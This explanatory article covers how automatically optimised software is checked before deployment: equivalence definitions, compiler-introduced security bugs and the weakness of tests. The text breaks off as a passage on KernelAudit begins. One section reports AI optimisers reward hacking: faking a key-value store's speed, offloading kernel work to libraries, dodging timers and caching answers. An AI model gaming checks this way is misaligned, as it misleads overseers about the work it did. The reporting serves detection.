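# Checking automatically optimised software before deployment: what people and tools each do best

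## What automatically optimised software is and what must be checked

Software optimisation means rewriting a program so that it runs faster or uses less memory, storage or energy while still doing the same job. Programmers do some of this by hand. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, have done much of it for decades, and more recently search programs and AI agents have begun to do it too. All three kinds of system are optimisers. The original program is the version that exists before an optimiser changes it, and a candidate is any rewritten version that the optimiser proposes. Deployment means putting a candidate into service on the servers, phones or laboratory machines where people depend on it.

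Before deployment, someone has to decide whether the candidate is fit to replace the original. The main requirement is equivalence, which means that the two programs agree on every observation that has to stay the same. Which observations those are depends on the program. A sorting routine must return the same list as before, but it may take less time. The usual checks are tests, proofs and code review.

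A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected output. Tests are unusually easy to write for optimised software because the original program supplies the expected output. Differential testing runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results. Many optimisers include such tests in a validator, a program that automatically accepts or rejects each candidate, usually by testing and timing it. But a test gives direct evidence only about the input it uses. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) therefore treats tests as partial specifications, meaning incomplete statements of what a program must do.

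A proof can show that the original program f and the candidate f′ give the same result, f(x) = f′(x), for every input x. This is derived from the rules of the programming language. In a machine-checked proof, a small program verifies every step, so the proof's correctness does not depend on how careful its writer was.

In code review, a person reads a proposed change and accepts it, refuses it or asks for changes. The reviewer normally sees the removed lines next to the added ones, with some explanation from the author. Language models now do some of this reading.

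### Four kinds of optimiser

A conventional compiler has the least freedom to depart from the original program. It applies a fixed set of transformations that its engineers wrote in advance. For example, the instcombine transformation in LLVM, a collection of compiler components, merges redundant instructions. Where a program adds 1 to X and then adds 1 to the result, instcombine substitutes a single instruction that adds 2. The engineers can check once that this is correct for every X, and the rule then works for every program. The gains are limited because, as *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) points out, such an optimiser finds only what its rules can express, and a rule about neighbouring additions will never produce a better way to sort.

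Superoptimisers search where compilers apply rules. In 1987 Massalin, in *Superoptimizer*, described a program that tries every sequence of processor instructions of length one, then every sequence of length two, and so on, until it finds one that computes the same function as the original. Massalin's opening example is the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A C compiler of the time produced nine instructions for it. The superoptimiser found four, without a single conditional jump, and they work like this:

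- Doubling x pushes its sign bit into the carry flag, a one-bit store in the processor that catches overflow.
- Subtracting a spare register from itself, and then subtracting the carry, leaves −1 in that register if x was negative and 0 otherwise.
- Negating the doubled x sets the carry flag if x was anything but zero.
- Doubling the spare register and adding the carry gives −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative x, 0 + 0 = 0 for zero, and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive x.

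Massalin's program rejected wrong candidates by running them, first on −1000, 0 and 456 and then on every integer from −1024 to 1024, and Massalin inspected the survivors by hand. This was feasible because the programs were tiny. The search grows exponentially with program length, which kept them short, and a dozen instructions took hours. Current superoptimisers do the final check with a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be satisfied. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes both the search and the solver's check as computationally demanding.

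Genetic improvement changes a program's source code, the text that programmers write, using a method borrowed from evolution. *Genetically improved BarraCUDA* (Langdon and Lam, 2017) describes its use on BarraCUDA, a program that matches short stretches of DNA against a reference genome on a graphics processor. The optimiser kept a population of 1,000 mutated variants. It compiled each one, ran it on about 160,000 DNA strings, and compared its answers and running time with those of the original. Variants that gave equivalent answers in less time could become parents, and the fastest half of the population had two children each, one by mutation and one by crossing with another parent. After 50 generations, the researchers tested the best variant on millions of DNA sequences that the search had not used. They evolved separate versions for two models of graphics card, then merged them by hand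 before release because a single version is easier to support. In newer work, such as *LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement* (2025), a language model writes the mutations.

An AI agent, here a language model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results, may discard the original algorithm. Poličar, Špendl and Hočevar (2026), in *Is manual software optimization a thing of the past?*, set Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 to work on counting graphlets, the small connected patterns inside a network that researchers use to characterise its structure. A widely used method, Orca, already avoids listing every pattern by working out the counts of larger patterns from those of smaller ones. The researchers required the agent's counts to match those of Orca and of brute-force enumeration exactly, then let it run for several hours without intervening. It produced an entirely new algorithm whose running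 time grows more slowly than Orca's as a network becomes denser. Domain experts, including Orca's original developers, then reviewed the result. Ye and colleagues' agents go further and deliver each rewrite with a machine-checked proof that it matches the original.

Optimised software is harder to check when the optimiser has more freedom to change it. Engineers can check a compiler's rule once, but a search program or an agent produces something new each time, so every candidate needs its own check. A reviewer can compare a mutated line with the line it replaced, but a new graphlet algorithm may have no lines that correspond to Orca's, in which case the reviewer can compare only what the two programs compute.

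### Four questions before deployment

The first thing to check is whether the candidate behaves as the original did, because it is easy to produce a program that is fast but wrong. Optimisation has an advantage over writing new software because the original program can serve as the specification. Ye and colleagues emphasise this advantage, since specifications are hard to write and often contain errors of their own. However, a candidate that reproduces a bug in the original is equivalent to it, so this check will not catch the bug.

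A separate check is whether the candidate is faster where it will run. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, stress how sensitive speed measurements are to noise, experimental design and the choice of workload, meaning the inputs the program handles during the measurement. A candidate can be faster than the original on a short list but slower on a long one, or faster on the laboratory's graphics card but slower on the one in the data centre. A faster program may also use more of other resources. One that stores earlier results to avoid recomputing them takes up more memory, and one that splits its work across several processors may finish sooner while using more processor time in total.

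Other requirements are never written down. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in the design of computing systems, describes some knowledge as "real, decisive, and hard to write down", and includes a code base's undocumented conventions in it. Security often depends on such knowledge. For example, a programmer may overwrite a password in memory with zeros as soon as the program has finished with it. No later instruction reads those zeros, so an optimiser may remove the overwriting as unnecessary. The resulting candidate returns the same results but leaves the password in memory. Readability is another unwritten requirement. The four-instruction sign function is correct, but Massalin called its logic "really convoluted", and anyone who has to change the code later must first work out why it works.

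Finally, the change must be worth having. Suppose a function accounts for 2% of a program's running time and a candidate makes it ten times faster. The program now needs 98% + 0.2% = 98.2% of its former time, a saving of 1.8%, and even an infinitely fast replacement could not save more than 2%. Nobody would notice this saving on one laptop, but it might free many machines across a large data centre. It must be weighed against the hours people spend reading the change, the upkeep of any new code it adds, and the chance that the checks have missed a fault.

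### A worked example: the missing key

A candidate can do well on some of these questions and fail on another, as a short C++ example shows. The example comes from the errors that *ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) lists for the Google system of the same name, which uses a language model to speed up code. Suppose a program keeps the lowest temperature, in whole degrees, that each weather station has reported. It holds these figures in a map, a data structure that stores one value under each key. The key k is the station, and v is a new reading. If k is missing from the map, the original program stores v; otherwise it stores the smaller of v and the old value. The candidate always stores the smaller of v and the value at k.

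```cpp
// original program
if (!lowest.contains(k)) {
    lowest[k] = v;
} else {
    lowest[k] = min(v, lowest[k]);
}

// candidate
lowest[k] = min(v, lowest[k]);
```

An optimiser might propose this change because each map lookup takes time, and the candidate avoids one by not checking whether k is present. The candidate is also shorter and, if anything, easier to read.

C++ gives no error when a program uses square brackets to read a map entry that does not exist. According to openSUSE's *std::map::operator[]* manual page, the brackets insert the missing key with a default value, which is 0 for an integer. If k is missing, the candidate therefore compares v with 0, a temperature that no station reported.

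| Entry at k beforehand | New reading v | Original stores | Candidate stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| missing | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| missing | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

When k is present, the two programs always give the same result. When k is missing, the original stores v and the candidate stores min(v, 0), which are equal only if v is zero or negative. So the fault appears only for a new station whose first reading is above zero. The false 0 then stays in the map, because no later reading above zero can replace it.

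A test catches the fault if k is missing from the map at the start and the reading is positive, such as 5. The faulty candidate passes if the reading is −3, or if the map already contains k, whatever the reading. Requiring tests to run every line of the candidate doesn't ensure that they catch the fault, because the candidate has only one line and each of these tests runs it.

A proof that the two programs are equivalent has to cover the case where k is missing, and it fails there because v and min(v, 0) differ when v is 5. An automatic prover may report those values as a counterexample. The fault goes undetected if the proof relies on a wrong model of C++, such as one in which the comparison never selects a missing entry, or if it covers only keys already in the map.

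A reader who remembers what the square brackets do can find the fault without running the code, and one who knows that the map holds temperatures may wonder why a station that opened in July has a record low of 0. But to a reader who doesn't have the rule in mind, the one line that replaced the original five seems to do just what the programmer meant, which is to keep the smaller value.

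## What an optimised program must keep the same

The weather-station candidate is faulty by any reasonable standard, but other candidates are harder to classify. One may return a total that differs from the original's in the sixteenth digit. Another may return exactly the right answer but take slightly longer when one bit of a secret key is 1. Whether these candidates are equivalent to the original depends on how strict the checker's definition of equivalence is and on what the checker observes.

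### From exact equality to tolerance

Under the strictest definition, the optimised program f′ must give the same result as the original f for every input x, written ∀x, f(x) = f′(x). For example, an optimised program can replace a loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n with the formula n(n + 1)/2, which gives the same total for every n in a single step. The three largest speedups in the study by Ye and colleagues, up to 128,292 times, came from replacing sums with formulas. Their agents worked in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker and sets no upper limit on whole numbers.

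The same rewrite can fail in C, because a 32-bit unsigned integer wraps round to 0 after 4,294,967,295. The loop and the formula agree for every n up to 65,535. If n is 65,536, the loop returns the correct total, 2,147,516,416, but the product n(n + 1) is too large to store. It wraps round to 65,536, and the formula returns half of that, 32,768.

A candidate program g may only need to match the original program f on inputs that meet a condition P, such as n ≤ 65,535. This requirement can be written as ∀x, P(x) → f(x) = g(x). If callers never pass a larger n, g can replace f outright. If they might, Ye and colleagues suggest a guarded version, which runs g when P holds and f otherwise. The guarded version equals f on every input, but it has to check P on each call.

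Refinement covers cases where the language gives the original program no single correct behaviour. C lets the compiler decide whether to call left or right first in the expression left() + right(). If left prints "L" and right prints "R", the original may print "LR" or "RL", and a compiled program that always prints "LR" is acceptable. C also does not define what happens in some operations, such as dividing an integer by zero. If the original divides by zero and never uses the quotient, the candidate may leave out the division and run normally where the original could have crashed.

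For these reasons Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, calls identical behaviour "too strong to be usable" as a requirement. Leroy's subject is CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Its weaker requirement, written for a single input x, is:

f is safe on x → Behaviours(f′, x) ⊆ Behaviours(f, x)

"Safe" means that f performs no undefined operation on x, and ⊆ means that the candidate may do only what the original was allowed to do. The relation runs in one direction. For example, shifting a binary number one place to the left doubles it, so an optimiser may replace x + x with a shift of x. In LLVM, the reverse replacement is a failure of refinement if x is an undefined value, as the blog post *Alive2 Part 3* explains, because each use of such a value may yield a different number. The shift uses x once and always gives an even number, whereas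 the sum uses it twice and may give an odd one.

The loosest definition requires only that the two results satisfy a chosen relation R: ∀x, R(f(x), f′(x)). Programs that work with fractions often need this. Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep about sixteen significant digits in the usual format, and round the result of every addition. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An optimiser that splits a long sum across several processors changes the order of the additions, so the optimised program fails exact equality. The program may still satisfy a bound on relative error, |f′(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε·|f(x)|, where ε is a small number such as 10⁻¹².

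Reordering can change much more than the last digit if large numbers cancel. Added from left to right, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶. A candidate that subtracts first gets 1, the true answer. The bound above rejects this candidate even though it is more accurate than the original, because the bound measures error against the original's output, f(x), and allows no error when f(x) is 0.

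Tolerances also add up. If each round of optimisation may change a program's result by up to ε, a hundred rounds may change it by up to 100ε. If each version must exactly equal the previous one, the last still equals the first. Limiting the total change when a tolerance is allowed requires comparing each new candidate with the first version, not the latest one.

### What can be observed besides the result

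None of the four definitions specifies what f(x) includes. A candidate program can return the right value but change something else that people notice.

| Observation | A rewrite that changes it |
|---|---|
| Errors | The candidate checks its arguments in a different order, so a call with two bad arguments produces a different error message. |
| Order of output | Several processors share the work, and each prints its lines as soon as it finishes. |
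| Files and network | The candidate saves up a hundred small writes and sends them to disk together, so a crash loses all of them. |
| Memory | The candidate keeps earlier results for reuse and runs out of memory on a small machine. |
| Timing | A password check stops at the first wrong character, so the delay shows how many characters were right. |

Checking methods differ in which behaviour they require to stay the same. Leroy's proof for CompCert covers the sequence of a program's inputs and outputs and whether the program ends, runs forever or performs an undefined operation, but not its running time. When Ye and colleagues translated existing programs into Lean, they compared the translation with the original on exit status (the number a program returns to signal success or failure), output bytes, changes to files, and whether the program ran out of time. Their equivalence proofs cover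 less, because Lean does not define what reading a file or using a network does. They propose to fix this by treating a program as a function from the responses it receives to the requests it sends. Two programs would then be equivalent if they sent the same requests whenever they received the same responses.

*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) defines program equivalence in a way that requires stating what an observer can see. The function vis picks out the moments at which the observer can see something of the running program, and obs gives what the observer sees at each of them. Two programs are equivalent for that observer if they can produce the same sequences of observations. For instance, suppose one program sets x = 5 and then y = x + 1, while another sets x = 3 and then y = x + 3. The programs are equivalent for someone who sees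 only the final value of y, which is 6 in both, but not for someone who also sees the final value of x.

### When the tolerance is larger than the answer

A badly chosen relation R can let through a program that does almost none of its work. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) describes such a case in KernelBench, a benchmark for kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. KernelBench accepts a kernel if each number in its output is within a fixed distance of the correct one, with slightly more error allowed for large numbers. The fixed distance was 0.01 for the 16-bit format the researchers used.

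One of the benchmark's tasks is softmax, which turns each row of a table into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each row in this task has 393,216 entries, so a typical correct entry is about 0.0000025. If a kernel returned only zeros, each entry would be wrong by about that amount, which is 1/4,000 of the tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that all-zero output would pass on 4 of the 60 tasks they examined.

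The two faulty kernels that passed in their experiments were wrong in other ways. One split each softmax row into chunks of 1,024 entries and made every chunk add up to 1, so whole rows added up to 384 instead of 1. Its measured speedup was 1.74 times, and for two days the researchers thought it was their best result. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and had a measured speedup of 283 times. The researchers investigated it only because such a speedup is physically impossible for a task limited by the speed of memory access.

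They instead measure the error relative to the size of the answer: ‖y′ − y‖ / ‖y‖ < 0.02, where y is the correct output, y′ is the kernel's output, and ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. All-zero output now has an error of exactly 1, fifty times the limit. They also check that softmax rows add up to 1, which exposes both faulty kernels. Different inputs would also have helped. If one number in a row is much larger than the rest, its softmax entry is close to 1, so an output of zero there is off by far more than 0.01.

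Relative error can be misleading because dividing by a number close to zero makes a harmless difference look enormous. An early version of the researchers' check allowed divisors as small as 10⁻¹², which made three correct kernels appear wrong by a factor of 10¹¹. No single tolerance suits every program, so someone has to know roughly how large the correct answers are and how much error the next step can tolerate.

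### Correct optimisations that lose security

Compilers can remove a program's protection against attackers without breaking any rule of the language. In the standard example, a programmer overwrites a password with zeros after using it, and the compiler deletes the overwrite because the program never reads the zeros. D'Silva and colleagues point out that researchers have formally proved this kind of optimisation correct. The proofs rest on a simplified model of the computer in which a function's local variables vanish when the function returns, so deleting the overwrite makes no difference. On a real machine, the variables stay in memory until something overwrites them, and an attacker who can read that memory can find the password.

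In the kernel's random-number code, Linux developers replaced the ordinary function for filling memory with memzero_explicit, which the compiler was not supposed to remove. They later had to patch that function twice, once because of GCC and once because of Clang, the two main C compilers. *Silent Bugs Matter*, by Xu, Lu and colleagues, includes this case. The researchers spent about 1,500 person-hours on 4,827 bug reports and Linux changes and found 122 security bugs that formally correct compilation had introduced. In 27 of them, the compiler failed to preserve a property that the language's rules do not cover, such as how long a secret stays in memory or how long an operation takes. The other 95 arose from assumptions that the rules allow a compiler to make. The researchers selected reports that already looked suspicious, so these figures do not show how often compilers cause such bugs.

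The commonest of those assumptions is that the program never performs an undefined operation. In C, adding to a signed integer that is already at its maximum is undefined. On most processors the result wraps round to a negative number, and programmers have long used that to detect the problem. Oh and Kim (2026), in *Detecting Compiler-Introduced Security Bugs via IR Mutation and Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, give this example:

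```c
if (offset + 10 < offset) {
    abort();   // stop: the number has wrapped round
}
```

The compiler assumes that offset + 10 never overflows. The sum is then never smaller than offset, so the compiler deletes the check. Refinement permits this because it places no requirement on inputs for which the original program's behaviour is undefined, even though an attacker can choose those inputs.

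Timing is harder to protect, because a program can leak a secret through it while every result stays correct. Processors take different amounts of time depending on which way a program branches and which memory addresses it reads. Cryptographers therefore write constant-time code, in which neither depends on the secret. In June 2024 Purnal, in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation*, reported that Clang was undoing this in ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers. A Mozilla bug report by jschanck, *Add defenses against compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber's poly_frommsg and similar functions*, sets the two forms side by side. In simplified form they are:

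```c
// as the cryptographers wrote it
mask  = -((msg >> j) & 1);   // all ones if the secret bit is 1, else all zeros
coeff = mask & 1665;

// as Clang may compile it
if ((msg >> j) & 1) coeff = 1665;
else                coeff = 0;
```

Both versions set coeff to 1665 if bit j of the message is 1 and to 0 otherwise, so comparing their results cannot distinguish them. But the second version branches on the secret bit. Purnal used the resulting difference in running time to recover a complete ML-KEM 512 key on a laptop in about ten minutes. Clang versions 15 to 18 produced the branch under several common settings.

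Other cryptographic software has the same weakness. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor, using many versions of GCC and LLVM. They ran each compiled program in an emulator several times and recorded every branch and memory address. They changed only the secret key between runs, so any difference had to come from the key. Of the 5,716 compiled programs, the compiler had introduced a branch that depended on the key in 429 (7.5%) and a memory access that did so in 368 (6.4%). These leaks appeared in five of the eight libraries, including HACL*, whose source code is formally proven to contain none. The researchers traced one leak in HACL* to instcombine, the LLVM transformation that merges redundant instructions. It detects that the mask arithmetic amounts to a choice between two values, and for some processors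 LLVM then turns that choice into a branch.

Not all of these differences would give an attacker a usable key, and Schneider and colleagues did not try to exploit them. However, eight runs per test can miss a difference that appears only for rare keys. The problem also occurs in a newer compiler than those they tested. *obliv-clang* (2026) shows Clang 21.1.0 producing a secret-dependent branch from code written to avoid one.

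### The original program as specification

Ye and colleagues argue that an optimiser needs no written specification, because equality with the original program specifies its behaviour completely. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The original program gives a definite result for every input, including cases that a written description might leave out.
2. The results it gives now are the ones its users want to keep.
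3. Those results include everything that has to stay the same.
4. If f(x) = f′(x) for every x, then replacing f with f′ changes no result anywhere.

As far as behaviour goes, a candidate that behaves the same as the original is therefore fit to replace it. This is useful in practice because every function in an existing code base already serves as its own specification, and the requirement stays the same however many algorithms an agent tries. If a written specification is used instead and omits some behaviour, the agent can drop that behaviour and still meet the specification.

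The fourth premise is true by the definition of equality. The first holds for the Lean functions in the study but not for C programs that perform undefined operations, which is why compilers use refinement instead of equality. Most objections concern the second and third premises.

One objection to requiring the same behaviour is that the optimised program inherits the original's bugs. The usual reply is to keep optimising and repairing separate. A programmer who finds a bug corrects the slow version first, and the corrected version becomes the new original. This makes checking easier, because a change that is supposed to alter only speed is much easier to check than one that also alters behaviour. The optimised program inherits good properties too. Leroy shows that if the original meets a specification and the compiled program refines the original, then the compiled program also meets that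 specification. The reply is sound, but somebody still has to find the bugs through a separate check.

Equality can also be stricter than necessary. For example, it forbids reordering a sum even when nobody uses its last digits. Ye and colleagues accept this and offer the looser forms, with a condition P or a relation R. They also suggest applying equality only at the boundary of a module, a group of functions that the rest of the program uses through a few entry points. The functions inside can then change freely as long as the entry points return the same results. A relation weaker than equality, such as the 0.01 tolerance in KernelBench, is again a partial specification, so a candidate may drop something callers rely on. Ye and colleagues advise deriving the relation from what callers observe, but this gives up part of the original advantage, because somebody has to find out what callers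 observe.

The security cases count against the third premise. An obvious reply is to include more in the result, and D'Silva and colleagues propose proofs over more detailed models of the machine. This works well for the erased password, because a candidate that leaves the password in memory is no longer equivalent to the original once the result includes the final contents of memory.

It doesn't work for timing, because a faster program is meant to have different timing, and requiring equality would rule out every optimisation. What cryptographers need is that the candidate's timing should not depend on the secret. If T(p, k) is the list of branches and memory addresses for public input p and secret key k, the requirement is:

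∀p, k₁, k₂: T(p, k₁) = T(p, k₂)

This formula compares the candidate with itself under two different keys and does not involve the original program. Schneider's emulator tests this formula for a handful of keys. In the discussion that followed Purnal's report, the cryptographer D. J. Bernstein described using one tool to establish that compiled code gives the right output on every input and another to look for branches and memory accesses that depend on secrets. Showing that the output is correct gives no evidence about whether the code contains such branches or accesses.

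Programmers can also state the requirement in the source code. *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes `__builtin_ct_select`, a function added to LLVM that chooses between two values and that the optimiser must not turn into a branch. In early tests it kept the constant-time property at every optimisation level. *Native ct.select support for ARM64* (Alexandre, 2026) shows that developers were still revising part of the work in May 2026. Even when the function is ready, programmers will have to know which values are secret and mark where they matter.

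### Choosing what to preserve

Choosing the observations and the relation takes human judgement, because the original program's code does not show which of its behaviours users rely on. For example, code that prints results in alphabetical order looks the same whether another program depends on that order or the programmer found it convenient. Once someone has made these choices, checking a candidate against them is technical work, and tools can do much of it.

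D'Silva and colleagues remark that work on compiler correctness usually leaves implicit the choice of what to observe about a program. Compiler developers and users then discover that they had made different choices. According to Xu and colleagues, when users report that an optimisation has removed a security check, compiler developers usually mark the report "invalid" because the compiler has kept everything the language standard requires.

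Careful readers with written rules also disagree. In *CISB-Bench*, Pradhan, Saini and colleagues (2026) asked two reviewers to judge independently whether the compiler had introduced a security bug in each of 429 small C programs from compiler bug reports. The rules required that the compiler caused the problem, that it changed the program's behaviour or a protection the programmer had requested, and that the change mattered for security. The reviewers agreed on 369 programs (86%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.66. In 52 of the 60 disagreements, the same reviewer saw a security bug and the other did not, which suggests that one of them applied a lower threshold throughout. Both were undergraduates who had taken compiler courses but had not practised on shared cases first, and the researchers had selected programs that looked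 suspicious. Specialists reviewing ordinary code might agree more often.

More skill at reading code would not settle every case, because some relevant facts lie outside the program. Whether a timing difference matters depends on who can measure it. It may expose a cryptographic key on a server that answers strangers, but be harmless on a laboratory machine with one user and no network connection. Similarly, changing the order of lines in a log file is safe unless another program, perhaps in another department, relies on that order.

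## Why passing the tests is weak evidence for an optimised program

Once someone has decided what must stay the same, the easiest check is differential testing, which runs both programs on the same inputs and compares their answers. If the original always gives the same answer to the same input, a single disagreement justifies rejecting the candidate. Agreement is weaker evidence. Suppose testers draw inputs at random from those the program will meet in use, and the candidate goes wrong on one such input in a thousand. Its chance of passing 3,000 tests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 3,000 passes make an error rate above 1 in 1,000 unlikely, but they could easily miss a rarer fault, or a fault on some kind of input that the testers never drew.

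Fuzzing widens the range of inputs by generating them automatically, often in the millions. Many fuzzers start from a few sample inputs and change them at random. Coverage-guided fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input runs, and make further changes to the inputs that reach new code. A tester who tries every n up to 1,000 never sees the 32-bit version of the formula n(n + 1)/2 fail. Random 32-bit numbers expose the fault within a few tries, because the loop and the formula disagree on about half of the larger values. But if a candidate were wrong for only one 32-bit number, a million random inputs would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including it. Coverage guidance helps when a fault sits in a branch that few inputs reach, but the formula and the one-line weather-station candidate have no branches.

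Mutation testing checks how well tests catch faults. Engineers plant small faults in a program, for example by changing < to ≤, and count how many make a test fail. Ye and colleagues used all three methods when they translated existing programs into Lean, since they had no proof that the translations were faithful. Agents wrote several translations of each program, and other agents turned cases where the translations gave different results into new tests, producing 33,671 tests for 40 programs. The researchers then planted 36 faults in nine of the original programs. The new tests caught 28 of them and the tests from an existing benchmark caught 17. Neither set caught seven of the faults. In a larger trial, the new tests caught 101 of 190 planted faults.

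Each planted fault that the tests miss reveals behaviour they run but do not check, which shows engineers where to add a test. However, planted faults are random, so the share that the tests catch is a poor guide to how the tests will perform against an optimiser that benefits from getting past them.

### How selection weakens a test

Optimisers often generate many candidates and keep whichever ones pass. Suppose an optimiser produces 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are correct improvements, and the tests pass all 10 of these and only 2% of the 990 wrong ones. The tests are right about 98% of the wrong candidates, yet they accept about 20 wrong candidates beside the 10 right ones. Two-thirds of what they accept is faulty. The same tests look much better when more of the candidates are correct to begin with:

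| Correct candidates among 1,000 | Wrong candidates accepted | Share of accepted candidates that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 10 | 20 | 66% |

To bring the last figure down to 1%, the tests would have to let through only about one in 10,000 wrong candidates. Ambitious optimisation is usually closer to the bottom row, because correct improvements become rarer as the easy ones run out.

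The calculation also assumes that wrong candidates pass by accident. An optimiser that uses test results to guide its next attempt can move towards programs that pass, whether or not they are correct, so the 2% may rise as the search goes on. If speed were unrelated to correctness, the fastest accepted candidate would be wrong two times in three. Choosing the fastest can raise that rate, because leaving out part of the work is one of the easiest ways to make a program faster.

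### Passing without doing the job

Researchers call it reward hacking when an optimiser scores well by exploiting a weakness in the check. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) describe two clear cases from their own system, Jitskit, whose agents write a complete key-value store (a database that keeps one value under each key) for a particular machine and workload. In one case, after about twelve rounds without progress, a store appeared to handle about six times as many requests per second. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that looks values up. The benchmark computed every value from its key and a small seed, so the store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on request. Every byte it returned was correct, but it could not have stored real data, because no formula generates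 real data.

The second case was in the index, which determines where each key's entry goes. A normal index scrambles the key first, so that similar keys spread out. The agent's index used the last bits of the key directly. This worked in the tests because the keys were closely packed whole numbers, so each got its own place. Text keys or widely spaced numbers would have collided, and the store would have returned wrong results without an error message.

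Liu and colleagues recommend filling the values with random data that the agent cannot reconstruct, restarting the store during the test, and shuffling the keys with a hidden seed. They also point out that the simple index would be legitimate if the real keys were always closely packed numbers and this was in the specification. It would then be a candidate that is correct under a condition P, so whether the same code is faulty depends on what someone has promised about the inputs.

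Programs that return wrong results often appear to run normally. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, asked six AI agents to write graphics-processor kernels for 440 cases from Alibaba's production systems. Among the kernels that compiled, 318 attempts failed, and in 257 of these the kernel ran normally and returned output of the right size and type but with the wrong numbers.

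Other candidates return the right numbers because an existing library computes them. Yang and colleagues had asked for kernels in FlyDSL, a programming language that the models had hardly met in training. The model Qwen3.7-Max passed 84.8% of the cases, but only 43.8% of its kernels' processor time went on FlyDSL code. Much of the rest went to library routines. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, list six forms of this behaviour from training a model to write kernels:

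- The program calls the library routine and contains no new kernel for the task.
- A new kernel copies the library's answer without changing it.
- A new kernel adds zeros or multiplies by ones.
- A new kernel does real work, but the program discards its output.
- The new kernel sits behind a condition that is never met, so the library always runs.
- The program defines a new kernel and never calls it.

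Comparing outputs cannot detect any of these, however strict the tolerance. Tehrani and colleagues use a tool that traces which functions the program refers to. It catches a kernel that nothing calls but not one that copies the library's answer, so they use a language model to judge cases of the second kind. The harm depends on how the program is used. A company that deploys it still gets correct results, but may gain no speed and has more code to maintain. The harm is greater in training, because the model is rewarded for an optimisation it did not make.

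Candidates can also corrupt the timing. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran an agent-based optimiser on NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 kernel tasks and flagged 14.5% of the submissions for reward hacking. Some submissions started work on a separate queue that the timer did not measure. Others saved the answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs, or replaced the timing function. In one case, the program recorded a sequence of GPU operations for later replay, but the recording missed the kernel, so the timed replays did nothing and finished almost at once. The first run had already computed the correct output and left it in memory.

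NVIDIA's validator now copies the inputs before each run, moves them to new memory addresses, and checks that the timing functions are still the originals. These defences target known tricks, but new ones keep appearing, so a person reviews every candidate before it becomes a baseline for scoring. Reading the source code has limits too, because some submissions contained precompiled machine code disguised as text.

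### What stricter tests found in accepted kernels

Ye and colleagues cite an audit, Shah and Shrestha's *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the kernels an optimiser's own checks had accepted. Shah and Shrestha started with Dr. Kernel, a public collection of AI-written kernels, and selected 3,134 that perform operations such as matrix multiplication and softmax. The collection does not record whether each kernel passed its tests, so they counted a kernel as accepted if it had a recorded speedup. They then removed kernels without suitable inputs and those that failed because of the compiler or the test environment, which left 2,638.

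They wrote twelve checks, ten of which applied to these kernels. The checks use very large and very small inputs, change the dimensions of the data, and run each kernel five times to see whether the outputs match byte for byte. One check puts infinities and NaNs into the input. NaN, "not a number", is the result of operations such as 0/0, and normally any later calculation that uses it also gives NaN, so engineers can see that something went wrong. A kernel that turns a NaN back into an ordinary number hides the error.

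Of the 2,638 kernels, 62.1% failed at least one check, and 39.5% (1,043 kernels) would have failed at any tolerance, for example because they lost a NaN or gave different answers on repeated runs. KernelBench's usual test, which uses five random inputs of fixed dimensions, accepted 1,487 kernels that the new checks rejected, and rejected only 14 that the new checks accepted.

One check, for lost NaNs and infinities, accounts for most of the 39.5% headline figure. Of the 1,043 kernels, 868 failed it, and without it the figure falls to 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha argue that the kernels were meant as drop-in replacements, so they should treat NaNs as the original does. This is a fair reading of equivalence, but a user whose data never contains a NaN would not notice the difference. Other faults were also common when tolerances were applied. On the varied inputs, 23.6% of the kernels to which the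 check applied gave wrong values, and 18.1% failed when the dimensions changed.

To test whether the checks were too strict, Shah and Shrestha ran them on seven of their own kernels, which they had verified separately. All seven passed, but one passed only after they added a missing check on its input, and they had used six of the seven to set the tolerances. They then traced 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged that 16 were plainly broken, 8 were wrong only under a strict enough tolerance, and 7 should not have counted. The faults may also be less common elsewhere. In a second collection, written in another GPU language, the comparable failure rate was 20.2% among 213 kernels.

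### KernelAudit and the cost of being strict

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, audited the validators as well as the kernels. They assembled 716 candidates from seven collections and compared the decisions of six validators with those of a slower audit of their own. To pass the audit, a candidate had to meet three dimensions of its contract, meaning the rules of its task:

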